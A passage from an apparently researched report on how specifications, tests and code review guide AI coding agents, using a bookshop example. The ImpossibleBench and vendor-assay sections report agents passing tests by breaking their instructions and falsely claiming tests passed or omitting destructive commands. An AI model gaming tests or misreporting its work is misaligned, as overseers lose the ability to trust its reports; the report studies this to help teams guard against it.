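Garg found a possible benefit on a harder task, a banking service with 20 rules that must always hold. A deliberately weak model passed 23.8% of the time, whether it wrote the code directly or produced a specification and code in one reply. The rate rose to 45% when it wrote the specification first and then implemented it in a fresh step. A strong model gained only about 2 points from the same process. With four runs per condition, the weak model's gain could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.18), and splitting the work into two steps also gave that model a second attempt at the problem.

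In Garg's experiment, the model wrote the specification from information it already had, so the specification could add reasoning but no new facts. The complete requirements in SWE-Clar added new facts, and the gains there were far larger.

An agent can also gather missing facts before it writes code. Vaughan (2026), in *SpecFirst and Behavioural Specification Elicitation*, reports on an experiment at Queen's University in which agents rebuilt a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. Adding a separate phase to work out and record the program's behaviour raised test pass rates by 6.9% to 21.3% across four models. This only works when something exists to investigate, so the bookshop's agent cannot discover the rules for gift cards by running a shop that does not sell them.

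### What people write when a template asks for it

So in the bookshop, a person has to supply the rules. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) tested whether a form helps people do this. In the study, 72 people wrote a Python function with ChatGPT-4o, a model far behind current ones. One task was to suggest meeting times within "typical working hours", without a definition of those hours.

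A third of the participants started without a template. Another third first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a longer one, which also asked for rules that always hold, forbidden behaviour, unusual cases and ways to choose between equally valid answers. On average, the code failed 21.5 of 33 hidden tests without a template, 19.7 with the short one and 11.4 with the longer one.

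The gap between the longer template and the other two conditions is large, but only one of the 24 people who used that template passed every test. In a simple comparison of the groups, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In a second analysis that adjusts for the task, the difference between the first and third groups is no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Onagh and Nayebi also rank the parts of a specification by how well they predict success, with invariants and prohibitions near the top and acceptance criteria at the bottom. The ranking is hard to use because only the shorter of the two templates had a heading for acceptance criteria, so whether a specification contained them mostly shows which group its author was in. This evidence is not a good reason to drop acceptance criteria from tickets.

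The longer template also changed people's confidence. Those without a specification overestimated their test results by about 23 percentage points, and those with the longer template underestimated theirs by about 22. The errors are about the same size, though Onagh and Nayebi describe the change as better calibration. Underestimating is safer when the code handles payments.

### Does a specification help the reviewer?

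Garg also had five experienced reviewers search agent-written banking code for departures from its intended design. They found 52.5% of the faults with the approved specification and 51.8% with only a list of the service's functions, and the specification raised the average review time from 27 to 48 minutes. It did help reviewers justify their findings. They tied 81% of them to a particular requirement when they had the specification and none when they did not.

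This was a review of finished code, so it does not test the claim that errors take less effort to correct in a plan than in code. Nobody appears to have tested this claim directly. An experiment could put the same mistakes into plans and into the code built from them, then compare how many mistakes reviewers catch in each and how long the repairs take.

### Choosing how much to write

O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* argues that total cost is lowest with a specification that falls short of a complete formal one but has enough examples and automatic checks that reviewers do not have to guess. Garg recommends the full process mainly for hard work with many constraints, and advises skipping it for prototypes and tasks the agent reliably gets right. That boundary moves as models improve, since the strong model gained so little.

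For the bookshop, the cancel button needs only its ticket. Gift cards justify a page of rules, for example:

> A card's balance never falls below zero. A refund goes back to whatever paid for the order. If a customer pays partly by card and cancels, each part returns separately. Sending a payment twice charges the card once. Staff cannot see full card numbers.

Class names and file paths belong in a separate plan, an arrangement the startup Vendict also uses. The developer can delete the plan after the merge because Git keeps a copy, but should keep the rules, preferably as tests.

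## How do tests guide an agent, and when do they mislead it?

The gift-card rules work better as tests than as sentences because a computer can run a test at any time. An automated test is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. A test written before the code defines what the change must do, and if it fails during the work, the agent can see how its code differs from that definition.

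The last acceptance criterion in the cancellation ticket could become this test, with amounts in pence:

```python
def test_cancelling_twice_refunds_once():
    order = paid_order(total=2000)
    cancel(order)
    cancel(order)
    assert order.state == "voided"
    assert queued_refunds(order) == [2000]
```

Each `assert` line is an assertion, a condition that must hold for the test to pass. The agent runs the test before it writes any code, and the test fails because the shop has no `cancel` function. The agent then writes one that voids the order and queues a refund. On the next run the first assertion passes, but the second fails, and the output shows `[2000, 2000]` where the test expected `[2000]`. The second call has refunded the customer again. The agent makes the function return early if the order is already voided, and the test passes.

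Suppose the developer had written a shorter test:

```python
def test_cancel():
    order = paid_order(total=2000)
    cancel(order)
    assert order.state == "voided"
```

A function that voids the order without refunding the customer would pass this test. The agent would see the same success message, but the customer would still be owed £20.

### Tests that come with the task

Good tests help agents considerably, but bad ones can do harm. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had agents fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. After an agent's first attempt, the harness ran a test and, if it failed, returned the output so the agent could revise its fix. This repeated with the same test for up to five rounds. The test came either from the project's developers or from a separate agent that had seen only the bug report and the original code.

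| Coding model and benchmark | Model that wrote the tests | No test feedback | Generated tests | Developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Verified | GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Verified | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Verified | Qwen3.5-35B | 61.2% | 57.3% | 69.4% |

The developers' tests raised the resolve rate by 8 to 12 points. The grading included those same tests, so a team's own tests will probably help less. Agents with test feedback also had more attempts, which may explain part of the gains. But extra attempts cannot explain why Qwen did worse with its own tests than with none (last row).

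The reason is the quality of the tests. A valid test for a bug fails on the faulty code and passes on the developers' fix. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a valid test for 87.8% of the bugs, and Qwen for 22.2%. An invalid test can push an agent to change correct code to meet a requirement that doesn't exist.

Even GPT-5.6 Sol's tests hardly helped on SWE-bench Pro. Tao and colleagues suggest that the tests covered too little, because each generated set focused on one behaviour. A typical fix on Pro must pass three of the developers' new test cases, compared with one on Verified. The bookshop's ticket has four acceptance criteria, several with more than one part, so it needs several tests.

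Agents also have to run the tests they receive. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), agents built web applications after receiving the same requirements and acceptance tests. Some had no tools for running the tests, while others worked in a loop that deployed the application, ran the tests and tried again. The loop raised accuracy from 65.1% to 87.3% for MiniMax M3 in a minimal agent, but did not improve accuracy for Qwen3.5.

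### Instructions to write tests first

In test-driven development, programmers write a failing test before the code that makes it pass. Teams often put this rule in their instruction files. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tested such an instruction on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model. The model solved 31 tasks both with and without the instruction. Its changes broke 6.08% of the existing tests without the instruction and 9.94% with it.

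The increase comes from very few tasks. Three Django tasks account for 603 of the 799 tests that broke with the instruction. On two of them, the agent without the instruction made no change, so it could not break anything. The share of changes that broke at least one test was about the same with the instruction (33.3%) as without it (30.2%). The result is therefore weak evidence that the instruction does harm, but it doesn't suggest that the instruction helps.

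Telling the agent which tests to run looks more useful. In a third condition, the agent also received a text file that listed the tests for each source file. It then broke 1.82% of the existing tests and solved 29 tasks. A few unusual tasks may have affected this figure too, but such guidance is easy to add. The bookshop could put "After changing `orders/`, run `pytest tests/orders`" in CLAUDE.md. The line needs to stay correct, since Mehtiyev and colleagues saw an outdated command of this kind run no tests. A warning about a slow test suite is also worth including, because such a warning saved Claude Code time in Khatri's experiment.

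### Tests that agents write for themselves

Most agents write tests unprompted, but how often they do has little connection with how many tasks they solve. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files in 83.6% of tasks and solved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

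The researchers then changed the prompts of four models. When asked to write test files, GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks, the same number as before, though it gained 27 and lost 27 others. Gemini 3 Pro, given the same request, solved 5 fewer. Kimi and DeepSeek v3.2 were asked to write no new test files. They solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks and read 49.0% and 32.9% fewer tokens, respectively. None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant, but the data are also consistent with a real loss of several percentage points for Kimi.

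Many of these files hardly test anything. For each task it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 lines that print a value and about 5 assertions. Printing can help an agent understand the code, but the agent has to judge for itself whether the printed value is right.

*Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured what a passing check proves. In its example, an agent is fixing a date-formatting function that handles regional formats wrongly. The agent writes a test that checks that the function returns text. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the fix, because the function always returned text.

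Xu and Wu recorded the tests and scripts that GPT-5.6 Sol ran in 643 attempts at 110 bugs, then reran each one on the original faulty code. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the faulty code. Checks that pass on both versions can show that the agent has broken nothing else, but not that it has fixed the bug. Of the attempts in which the agent received no extra feedback, 23.8% ended with no other kind of passing check.

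Tests written by weaker models are more likely to mislead. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the median test from Qwen3-Coder 30B contained no assertions, so it could fail only if the program crashed. On a fixed set of repairs, the model's tests accepted 30% of the wrong ones and rejected 32% of the correct ones. After training that rewarded tests for catching deliberately broken versions of a fix, the median test had 11 assertions, and the model's tests accepted 12.6% of the wrong repairs. When the untrained model wrote the repairs and the trained model wrote the tests, the resolve rate rose from 31.9% to 36.5%.

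Chen and colleagues changed the number of tests and found little effect, while Tao and Mohsin changed their quality and found clear gains. This difference in what they changed helps explain why their results differ. Better models can still write tests that miss their own mistakes. In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a compiler-based framework for numerical computing, 68.6% of Claude 4.7's failed attempts passed at least 90% of the tests the agent had written itself.

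### How the form of feedback changes behaviour

A test normally reports only whether it passed or failed. Xu and Wu tried adding a message after each passing check. In one group of runs, the message was a general reminder that a passing check may cover only part of the issue. In another, it showed whether the same check also passed on the original faulty code. A third group received no message.

| Message after a passing check | Runs whose passing checks never tested the bug | Tasks solved |
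|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 65.9% |
| General reminder | 21.4% | 66.0% |
| Result on the faulty code | 13.6% | 66.8% |

The specific message made agents collect better evidence than the reminder did, by a larger margin than chance would usually produce, but it did not make them solve more tasks. An agent may write a better test and find that its fix was already right, or it may still miss part of the problem. Better evidence could still help a reviewer decide whether to trust the change.

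The specific message's advantage did not carry over to another model. In a smaller trial on 20 tasks with GPT-5.6 Terra, the general reminder reduced the share of runs without real evidence by 7.5 points, and the specific message added nothing further. Another trial on the same 20 tasks used a harness that made GPT-5.6 Sol submit a plan and complete a verification phase. Without any messages, only 8.3% of its runs lacked real evidence, compared with 18.9% in the ordinary loop. These trials are too small to be conclusive, but the required verification step may account for much of the improvement.

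More detailed feedback does not always help an agent. *WatchPoint* (2026) had a second model diagnose faults in web applications and report them to the coding agent. The reports helped weak coding models, but stronger ones could already correct themselves from the test errors, and the extra diagnosis could distract them. For the bookshop, an error that shows the expected refund, the actual refund and the line that failed is probably enough.

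### Weak and overly strict tests in SWE-bench

Researchers who rely on hidden tests have the same problem as agents, because those tests weren't written to judge other people's solutions. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared patches that had passed these tests with the developers' fixes and found that 29.6% behaved differently. Some of the differences were harmless, but the auditors judged 28.6% of the differing patches certainly wrong, or about 8% of all passing patches.

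In 2026 attention turned to the opposite fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One change to pylint, a Python checker, added a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import it by name, but the issue never mentions it, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
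- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. A change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three faults in one function, and the description covers only one.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

OpenAI considers these 82 of the 500 tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written, even for the best model or a person. *SLR-Eval* reports a best score of 97% for September 2026. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the agent failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks.

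Memorization is a likely reason. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that a later version had introduced it. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's page for the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

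Flawed tests and memorised fixes distort comparisons of the same agent with and without a document less than they distort rankings of models, because they are the same in both conditions. But they also increase the number of tasks whose result no document can change.

### When a test contradicts the request

Suppose an old test in the bookshop's code checks that a paid order can only move to packed, but the cancellation ticket requires paid orders to become voided. If the developer also asks the agent to make every test pass, no correct change can satisfy both instructions.

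*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such conflicts on purpose. It uses tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, with tests that a model has altered. In one version, a single test expects a wrong answer. In the other, two tests contradict each other. The agent had instructions to follow the written request, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong. It could submit up to ten times and learned which tests had failed. Passing the tests required breaking the instructions, so the ideal pass rate is zero.

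GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the short problems with one wrong test. The newer Claude models of the time passed such tasks less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed up to 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of the time when the instructions dropped the demand to pass all tests and only asked them to follow the specification and leave the tests unchanged. On the SWE-bench tasks, which already used the strict wording, a looser version raised GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 66%.

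Zhong and colleagues also changed the agent's working conditions:

- Hiding the tests reduced the rate to nearly zero, but agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.
- Making the tests read-only kept most of the benefit of having tests and helped particularly with Claude Opus 4.1. It did not stop every improper pass.
- Allowing repeated submissions raised the average rate across models from 33% to 38%, while the share of ordinary tasks solved rose from 80% to 83%.
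- Letting the agent end the task by asking for a human reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 changed much less.

All these models date from 2025. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each agent worked in small repositories that offered both a correct solution and a shortcut that looked finished. In one kind of task, a test disagreed with the code. In 12 runs, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice.

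That is encouraging, but the rates are not comparable with those from ImpossibleBench, whose tasks, unlike these, had no honest solution and whose agents were repeatedly told that they had failed. The newer study also compared the agents' final messages with the commands they had run. In 5 of 18 runs, Gemini CLI claimed that tests passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Claude Code did one of these in 2 runs, and most of the other agents never did. A team can avoid relying on such reports by rerunning the tests in continuous integration.

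The bookshop's developer could add to CLAUDE.md: "If a test contradicts the ticket, stop and report it. Do not change the test." The ticket should also mention any old test that the change makes obsolete.

### Mocks, and assertions that people approve

A test can also pass because it replaces the part that would have failed. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a fake payment service that records requests without moving money. Mocks make tests fast and are sometimes the only safe option. But if a test for the cancel button replaces the refund queue with a mock, it can check only that `cancel` called the queue, and it still passes if the real queue would reject the order.

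Agents seem to use mocks more than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python repositories. Agents added mocks in 36% of their test commits, compared with 26% for other commits. The study did not assess whether those mocks were appropriate, and agents may have worked on code that needs them more often. It recommends that teams put guidance on mocks in their instruction files. For the bookshop, a suitable rule would be "Mock the payment company, but use the real refund queue."

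People judge assertions badly, so reviewers may miss poor tests. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. They rated their confidence at roughly 4 out of 5 in both cases.

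One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. An incorrect assertion for this function failed on some correct results when the first list contained a repeated element. Of the participants who saw it, 10% recognised that it was wrong, while 92% recognised the correct assertion as correct.

Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy. When a comment left out part of an assertion, participants were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment. The survey used older models and single assertions without the rest of a project, and a reviewer at work can also run the code. Still, the fact that a generated test looks plausible is weak evidence that it is right.

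### Keeping tests informative

Tests should come from someone other than the agent that writes the code, or at least be written before the code exists. Xu and Wu cite work by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), who found that tests written after seeing a wrong implementation catch fewer faults than tests written independently. The startup Vendict uses a separate test designer for this reason.

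A Django bug in Tao and colleagues' study shows the benefit of having a separate agent write the tests. The code had to reject a list given in place of another type. The coding agent's first fix checked the type only if the value counted as true, and Python counts an empty list as false. The separate agent's test used an empty list and failed, so the coding agent changed the condition to check any value other than `None`. If the coding agent had written the test itself, it would probably have overlooked the empty list there too. But both agents work from the same ticket, so they can still misread it in the same way.

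The team should also confirm that each new test can fail, which for a bug means running the test on the old code. Mohsin and colleagues built this into a search procedure that gave no credit to a test if it passed both with and without the fix. The procedure solved 52.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 46.8% for picking the best of eight independent attempts, and used about half as many steps. But a test that fails on the old code can still reject a correct solution. In Xu and Wu's study, 26.9% of the checks that failed on the faulty code and passed on the agent's fix also failed on the developers' fix.

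When a feature is new, a test's failure on the old code proves very little, because any test of `cancel` fails before the function exists. For each acceptance criterion, the developer can instead think of a plausible wrong change and check that some test catches it.

| Acceptance criterion | Wrong change that a test should catch |
|---|---|
| A paid order becomes voided with one full refund | The function voids the order and queues no refund |
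| A packed order stays as it is | The page hides the button, but the server still accepts the request |
| Nobody can cancel another customer's order | The server checks that the customer has logged in, but not who owns the order |
| Sending the request twice produces one refund | The second request queues another refund |

An agent can make these wrong changes temporarily, one at a time, and run the tests after each. If the tests still pass, they lack a check that would catch that change.

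Finally, the agent should not be able to edit the tests used to judge its work. Tao and colleagues froze the generated tests during revision, and ImpossibleBench supports making existing tests read-only. In Claude Code, a hook could block changes to the bookshop's approved tests while letting the agent add new ones in another folder. The agent also needs a way to report that a protected test is wrong. Otherwise, when a test is outdated, the agent has to choose between following the ticket and passing the test.

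## What do agents learn from code review?

The bookshop's agent can write code that passes every test but is not what the team wants. Suppose it writes a new function to format the refund on the cancellation page, although the shop's code already has one for formatting prices. A reviewer comments on the pull request: "Use `format_price` from `shop/money.py`."

The agent that opened the pull request may receive the comment, revise the code and reply, as *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes. But the model does not change, so an agent that works on prices next week starts without the comment unless someone has turned it into a rule in a file that the harness loads, such as CLAUDE.md. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), the model may also write such files from a developer's corrections.

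### What reviewers ask for

Most research on reviews of agents' work uses AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. Researchers usually study the 33,596 from projects with more than 100 stars. Maintainers merged 71.5% of these and closed 21.6% without merging, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026). They merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests and 43.0% of Copilot's. The collection dates from 2025, so these agents ran on models that are now old.

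In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), 90.6% of agent pull requests had no recorded review comment, although maintainers may have read them without commenting.

Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, sorted 19,007 comments from AIDev by theme. The largest group (38.5%) concerned the code's logic and whether it worked, followed by simplifying the code (14%), documentation (11.4%), style (10.3%) and undoing a change (10%). Security was the main theme in 5.6% of rejected pull requests and 3.1% of merged ones. Documentation was the main theme in 6.4% of rejected pull requests and 12.5% of merged ones, perhaps because reviewers ask for better documentation once they are satisfied with the code.

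A small language model assigned the themes, and its choices matched a person's on 79% of a sample. A bigger problem is that many of the reviewers may not be people. AI agents wrote 71.6% of the review comments in a similar set of AIDev pull requests, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). Haider and Zimmermann do not mention removing such comments, so the themes may partly show what AI reviewers look for.

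*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined human and AI reviewers' comments separately, using 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 GitHub projects, up to November 2025. More than 95% of AI reviewers' comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect. Human reviewers also asked why the author had done something, in 31% of their reviews of human code and 17% of their reviews of agents' code. In 4% to 6% of reviews, they passed on knowledge of the project, such as which existing file to use as a model. Code authors adopted 75.8% of the code suggestions in these knowledge-sharing reviews, a higher rate than for any other type.

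Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often reviewers point to code outside the change. In one case, an agent had documented a function in Arize's Phoenix project, and the reviewer recommended highlighting a more commonly used asynchronous version, which was in a file the pull request did not touch. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named existing code in this way, and the true share is probably higher because Farrag's program misses many references. Such comments were more common in larger repositories for both agents' and humans' pull requests, with no clear difference between the two.

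### What happens after the comment

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged pull requests from AIDev. In 79.1% they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for or made a change. In 7.7% the agent revised its code after feedback, and in another 7.7% a reviewer changed the code directly. Reviewers mostly dealt with missing tests, continuous integration settings and project conventions, and less often with the code's main function.

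Getting an agent to make a requested change can take several rounds of review. Zhong and colleagues found that when people reviewed human code, 47.6% of conversations led to a change without further discussion, compared with 17.5% when they reviewed agents' code. The 17.5% figure understates how often agents made the change, because two thirds of the conversations about their code continued after the reviewer's first comments. In one, a reviewer asked Copilot to move some changes to a separate pull request. Copilot offered to create it, then said it could not create pull requests. After 16 turns, the reviewer asked it to say so "before you offer to do something that you cannot do".

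A resolved review thread is weak evidence that anyone fixed the problem, because developers can close a thread without changing anything. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) measures how many of 54,713 AI review comments developers resolved. Zhong and colleagues instead checked the merged code and found that it contained 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. For 11.2% of the unadopted AI suggestions they examined, someone said they had fixed the issue, but no commit contained the fix.

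A later edit can also undo a correct fix. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less. A reviewer reports that it accepts −3. The first fix rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. The second moves the check to a helper function and rejects zero too. A later edit to the helper lets zero through again, but the review thread is still marked "resolved". Alenezi proposes keeping a test for each comment and rerunning it whenever the code it depends on changes. On artificial revision histories, this caught about 80% of the problems that came back. The bookshop can get much of the benefit by adding a test to its normal suite for each bug a reviewer reports.

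Rejected pull requests often contain little feedback. Of the 353 that Peralta and colleagues examined, 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests, 31.2% were closed for process reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), only 13 of 600 rejected pull requests (2%) were in the category that includes agents ignoring a reviewer's instructions. Most of the 600 had no meaningful response from a reviewer, so the low figure is weak evidence of how well agents take feedback. Size is one avoidable cause of rejection. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), every pull request that reviewers rejected for being too large came from an agent.

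### Requirements that the tests leave out

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows how much review adds by comparing test results with maintainers' decisions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. It did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

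Maintainers do not always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers as judges than with the tests.

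The reasons included verbose code, departures from the project's standards, damage to other code and failure to fix the reported problem. Tests could in principle catch the last two. A team can write rules about the first two in an instruction file or check for them with a linter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so newer models may have narrowed the gap further.

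The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. However, METR made approval easier by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems.

### From a comment to a standing rule

Developers mostly change an agent's rules after it has made a mistake. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a survey by Cai and colleagues in which 78% of 99 practitioners reported doing this, usually by adding a prohibition. Cai and colleagues also examined the code affected by 160 rule changes and, according to Ghimire and Damian, found that it followed the rules more often afterwards.

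Hassanzadeh Aliabadi studied six weeks of work in one person's repository of notes and scripts for job applications, language learning and paperwork, which three agent tools edited every day. Whenever an agent made a mistake that could happen again, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi wrote a rule or an automatic check and logged the reason. The work involved no pull requests or colleagues, but the process resembles a team turning review comments into rules.

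The log contains 118 failures. Outdated documentation was the largest group, with 48 failures, 35 of them found in a single day of audits. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi responded to 23 failures with a written rule, to 38 with code such as a hook or a linter check, and to 57 by only correcting the document. A similar failure happened again in 39 cases but not in 8. The other 71 were too recent or too poorly recorded to tell.

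The rules grew quickly. AGENTS.md grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks, at which point Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check that limits its size. The file had shrunk to 1,435 words by the end, but much of the text had moved into skills and the instruction files of subfolders. The rule text as a whole grew from 4,921 to 17,366 words in 18 days. Merging repeated rules by hand cut it by about a third, but it then grew another 27% in three weeks.

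The automatic checks also caused problems. One blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, but the same check missed the real command when an agent wrote it slightly differently. A background job for syncing copies of the repository caused file conflicts while agents were working.

### Which comments should become rules

Nobody appears to have tested which review comments are worth keeping. The evidence on instruction files suggests keeping a comment permanently if it will apply to other changes and agents would not discover its content by themselves. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) recommends writing down which approaches are unacceptable and how to check that a fix works, two things that many rejected fixes got wrong.

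| Reviewer's comment in the bookshop | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| "Move the button below the total." | Fix it in this pull request only |
| "This refunds the customer twice." | Fix it and add a test |
| "Use `format_price` from `shop/money.py`." | Fix it, and add a line to CLAUDE.md if it happens again |
| "Every change of state belongs in the audit log." | Add a rule now, and a test if possible |
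| "Why doesn't this call the payment company directly?" | Answer it, and link CLAUDE.md to the note on the refund queue |

When a mistake does little harm, it makes sense to wait until it happens again before writing a rule, because one agent's odd choice may never return. But a missing audit log entry may go unnoticed for months, so it makes sense to add that rule after the first one. A rule should also state where it applies. "Don't add new functions" would prevent a second `format_price`, but it would also stop agents from writing functions the shop needs. Even a good rule works only some of the time, as Voria and colleagues found in ordinary commits, so a mistake that could do serious harm also needs a check.

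### When to delete a rule

Instruction files seldom shrink unless developers deliberately cut them. In Chakrabarti's study of 1,867 repositories, cited by Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, the files grew by an average of 226%, and developers deleted old instructions less readily than recent ones.

Some of the old rules may no longer be necessary. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi restored the repository to its state just before five of the fixes and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeat the original tasks, three times with each fix and three times without. In one task, the agent had to add a skill and update the number of skills mentioned in other documents. It left wrong numbers in all three runs without the fix and in neither of the two completed runs with it. In three other tasks, the agent did not repeat the old mistake with or without the fix. It declined the fifth task because a different rule required it to put off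 minor work when a deadline was close.

Only one of those three tasks shows that a written rule may be unnecessary. Sonnet was asked about a decision that a later log entry had reversed, and it read the newest entry first even without the rule requiring this. In another task, the instructions always included a ban on a punctuation mark, so the task tested only the linter check. In the third, the agent never attempted the dangerous command that the hook would have blocked.

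Three runs are also too few to show that a mistake is gone. If an agent still makes it in one run out of five, three runs in a row will be clean 51% of the time (0.8³). You need 29 clean runs to be 95% confident that the mistake occurs in fewer than one run in ten, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in total. Tasks in a real codebase cost more, but at the $0.47 per task that GPT-5.2 needed in the ETH Zurich experiment, 29 runs would cost about $14.

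Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made a rule necessary and setting a date to test it again. This suits rules that correct a model's habits, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", but a fact about the business does not become obsolete when the model improves. The bookshop should delete its rule about packed orders only when the warehouse can reopen boxes. A hook that blocks a destructive command is also worth keeping after many clean runs, because it takes up no context and the mistake could do serious damage.

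### Unfounded comments from AI reviewers

Agents can also review code, and many teams use them because human reviewers cannot keep up. A developer in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing an agent's work by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it.

AI reviewers miss faults and report faults that do not exist. The best agent found about a third of the real defects in the benchmark *CR-Bench-v2* (2026). In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Claude models reviewed 55 patches that looked right but were wrong. When the models were set to reason for longer, Opus named the actual defect in 40% of the patches, up from 22%. Sonnet also reached 40%, and Haiku reached 31%.

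Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers replied to but did not adopt. The most common reason (28.7%) was that the suggestion was wrong, for instance because it would break the build or conflict with the rest of the project. In another 24.0% the developer fixed the problem differently, and in 16.4% there was nothing to fix.

False alarms are common partly because most changes are correct. Suppose a reviewer rejects 85% of faulty changes and 5% of correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty, it rejects 85 faulty and 45 correct ones, so 35% of its rejections are mistaken. If 300 are faulty, it rejects 255 faulty and 35 correct ones, and the share falls to 12%. The 85% and 5% rates are invented, but they reproduce the estimates in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), which tested six AI reviewers on short functions. With a different set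 of labels for which functions were correct, the mistaken share rose to 59% and 27%. Asking again turned only 28 of 167 rejections of correct programs into acceptances.

Wrong review comments matter more when the code's author is an agent, because it may act on all of them. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent used written checking procedures to review its own patches for the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The review fixed 8 failing patches and broke 2 that had passed.

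### A reviewer without a specification

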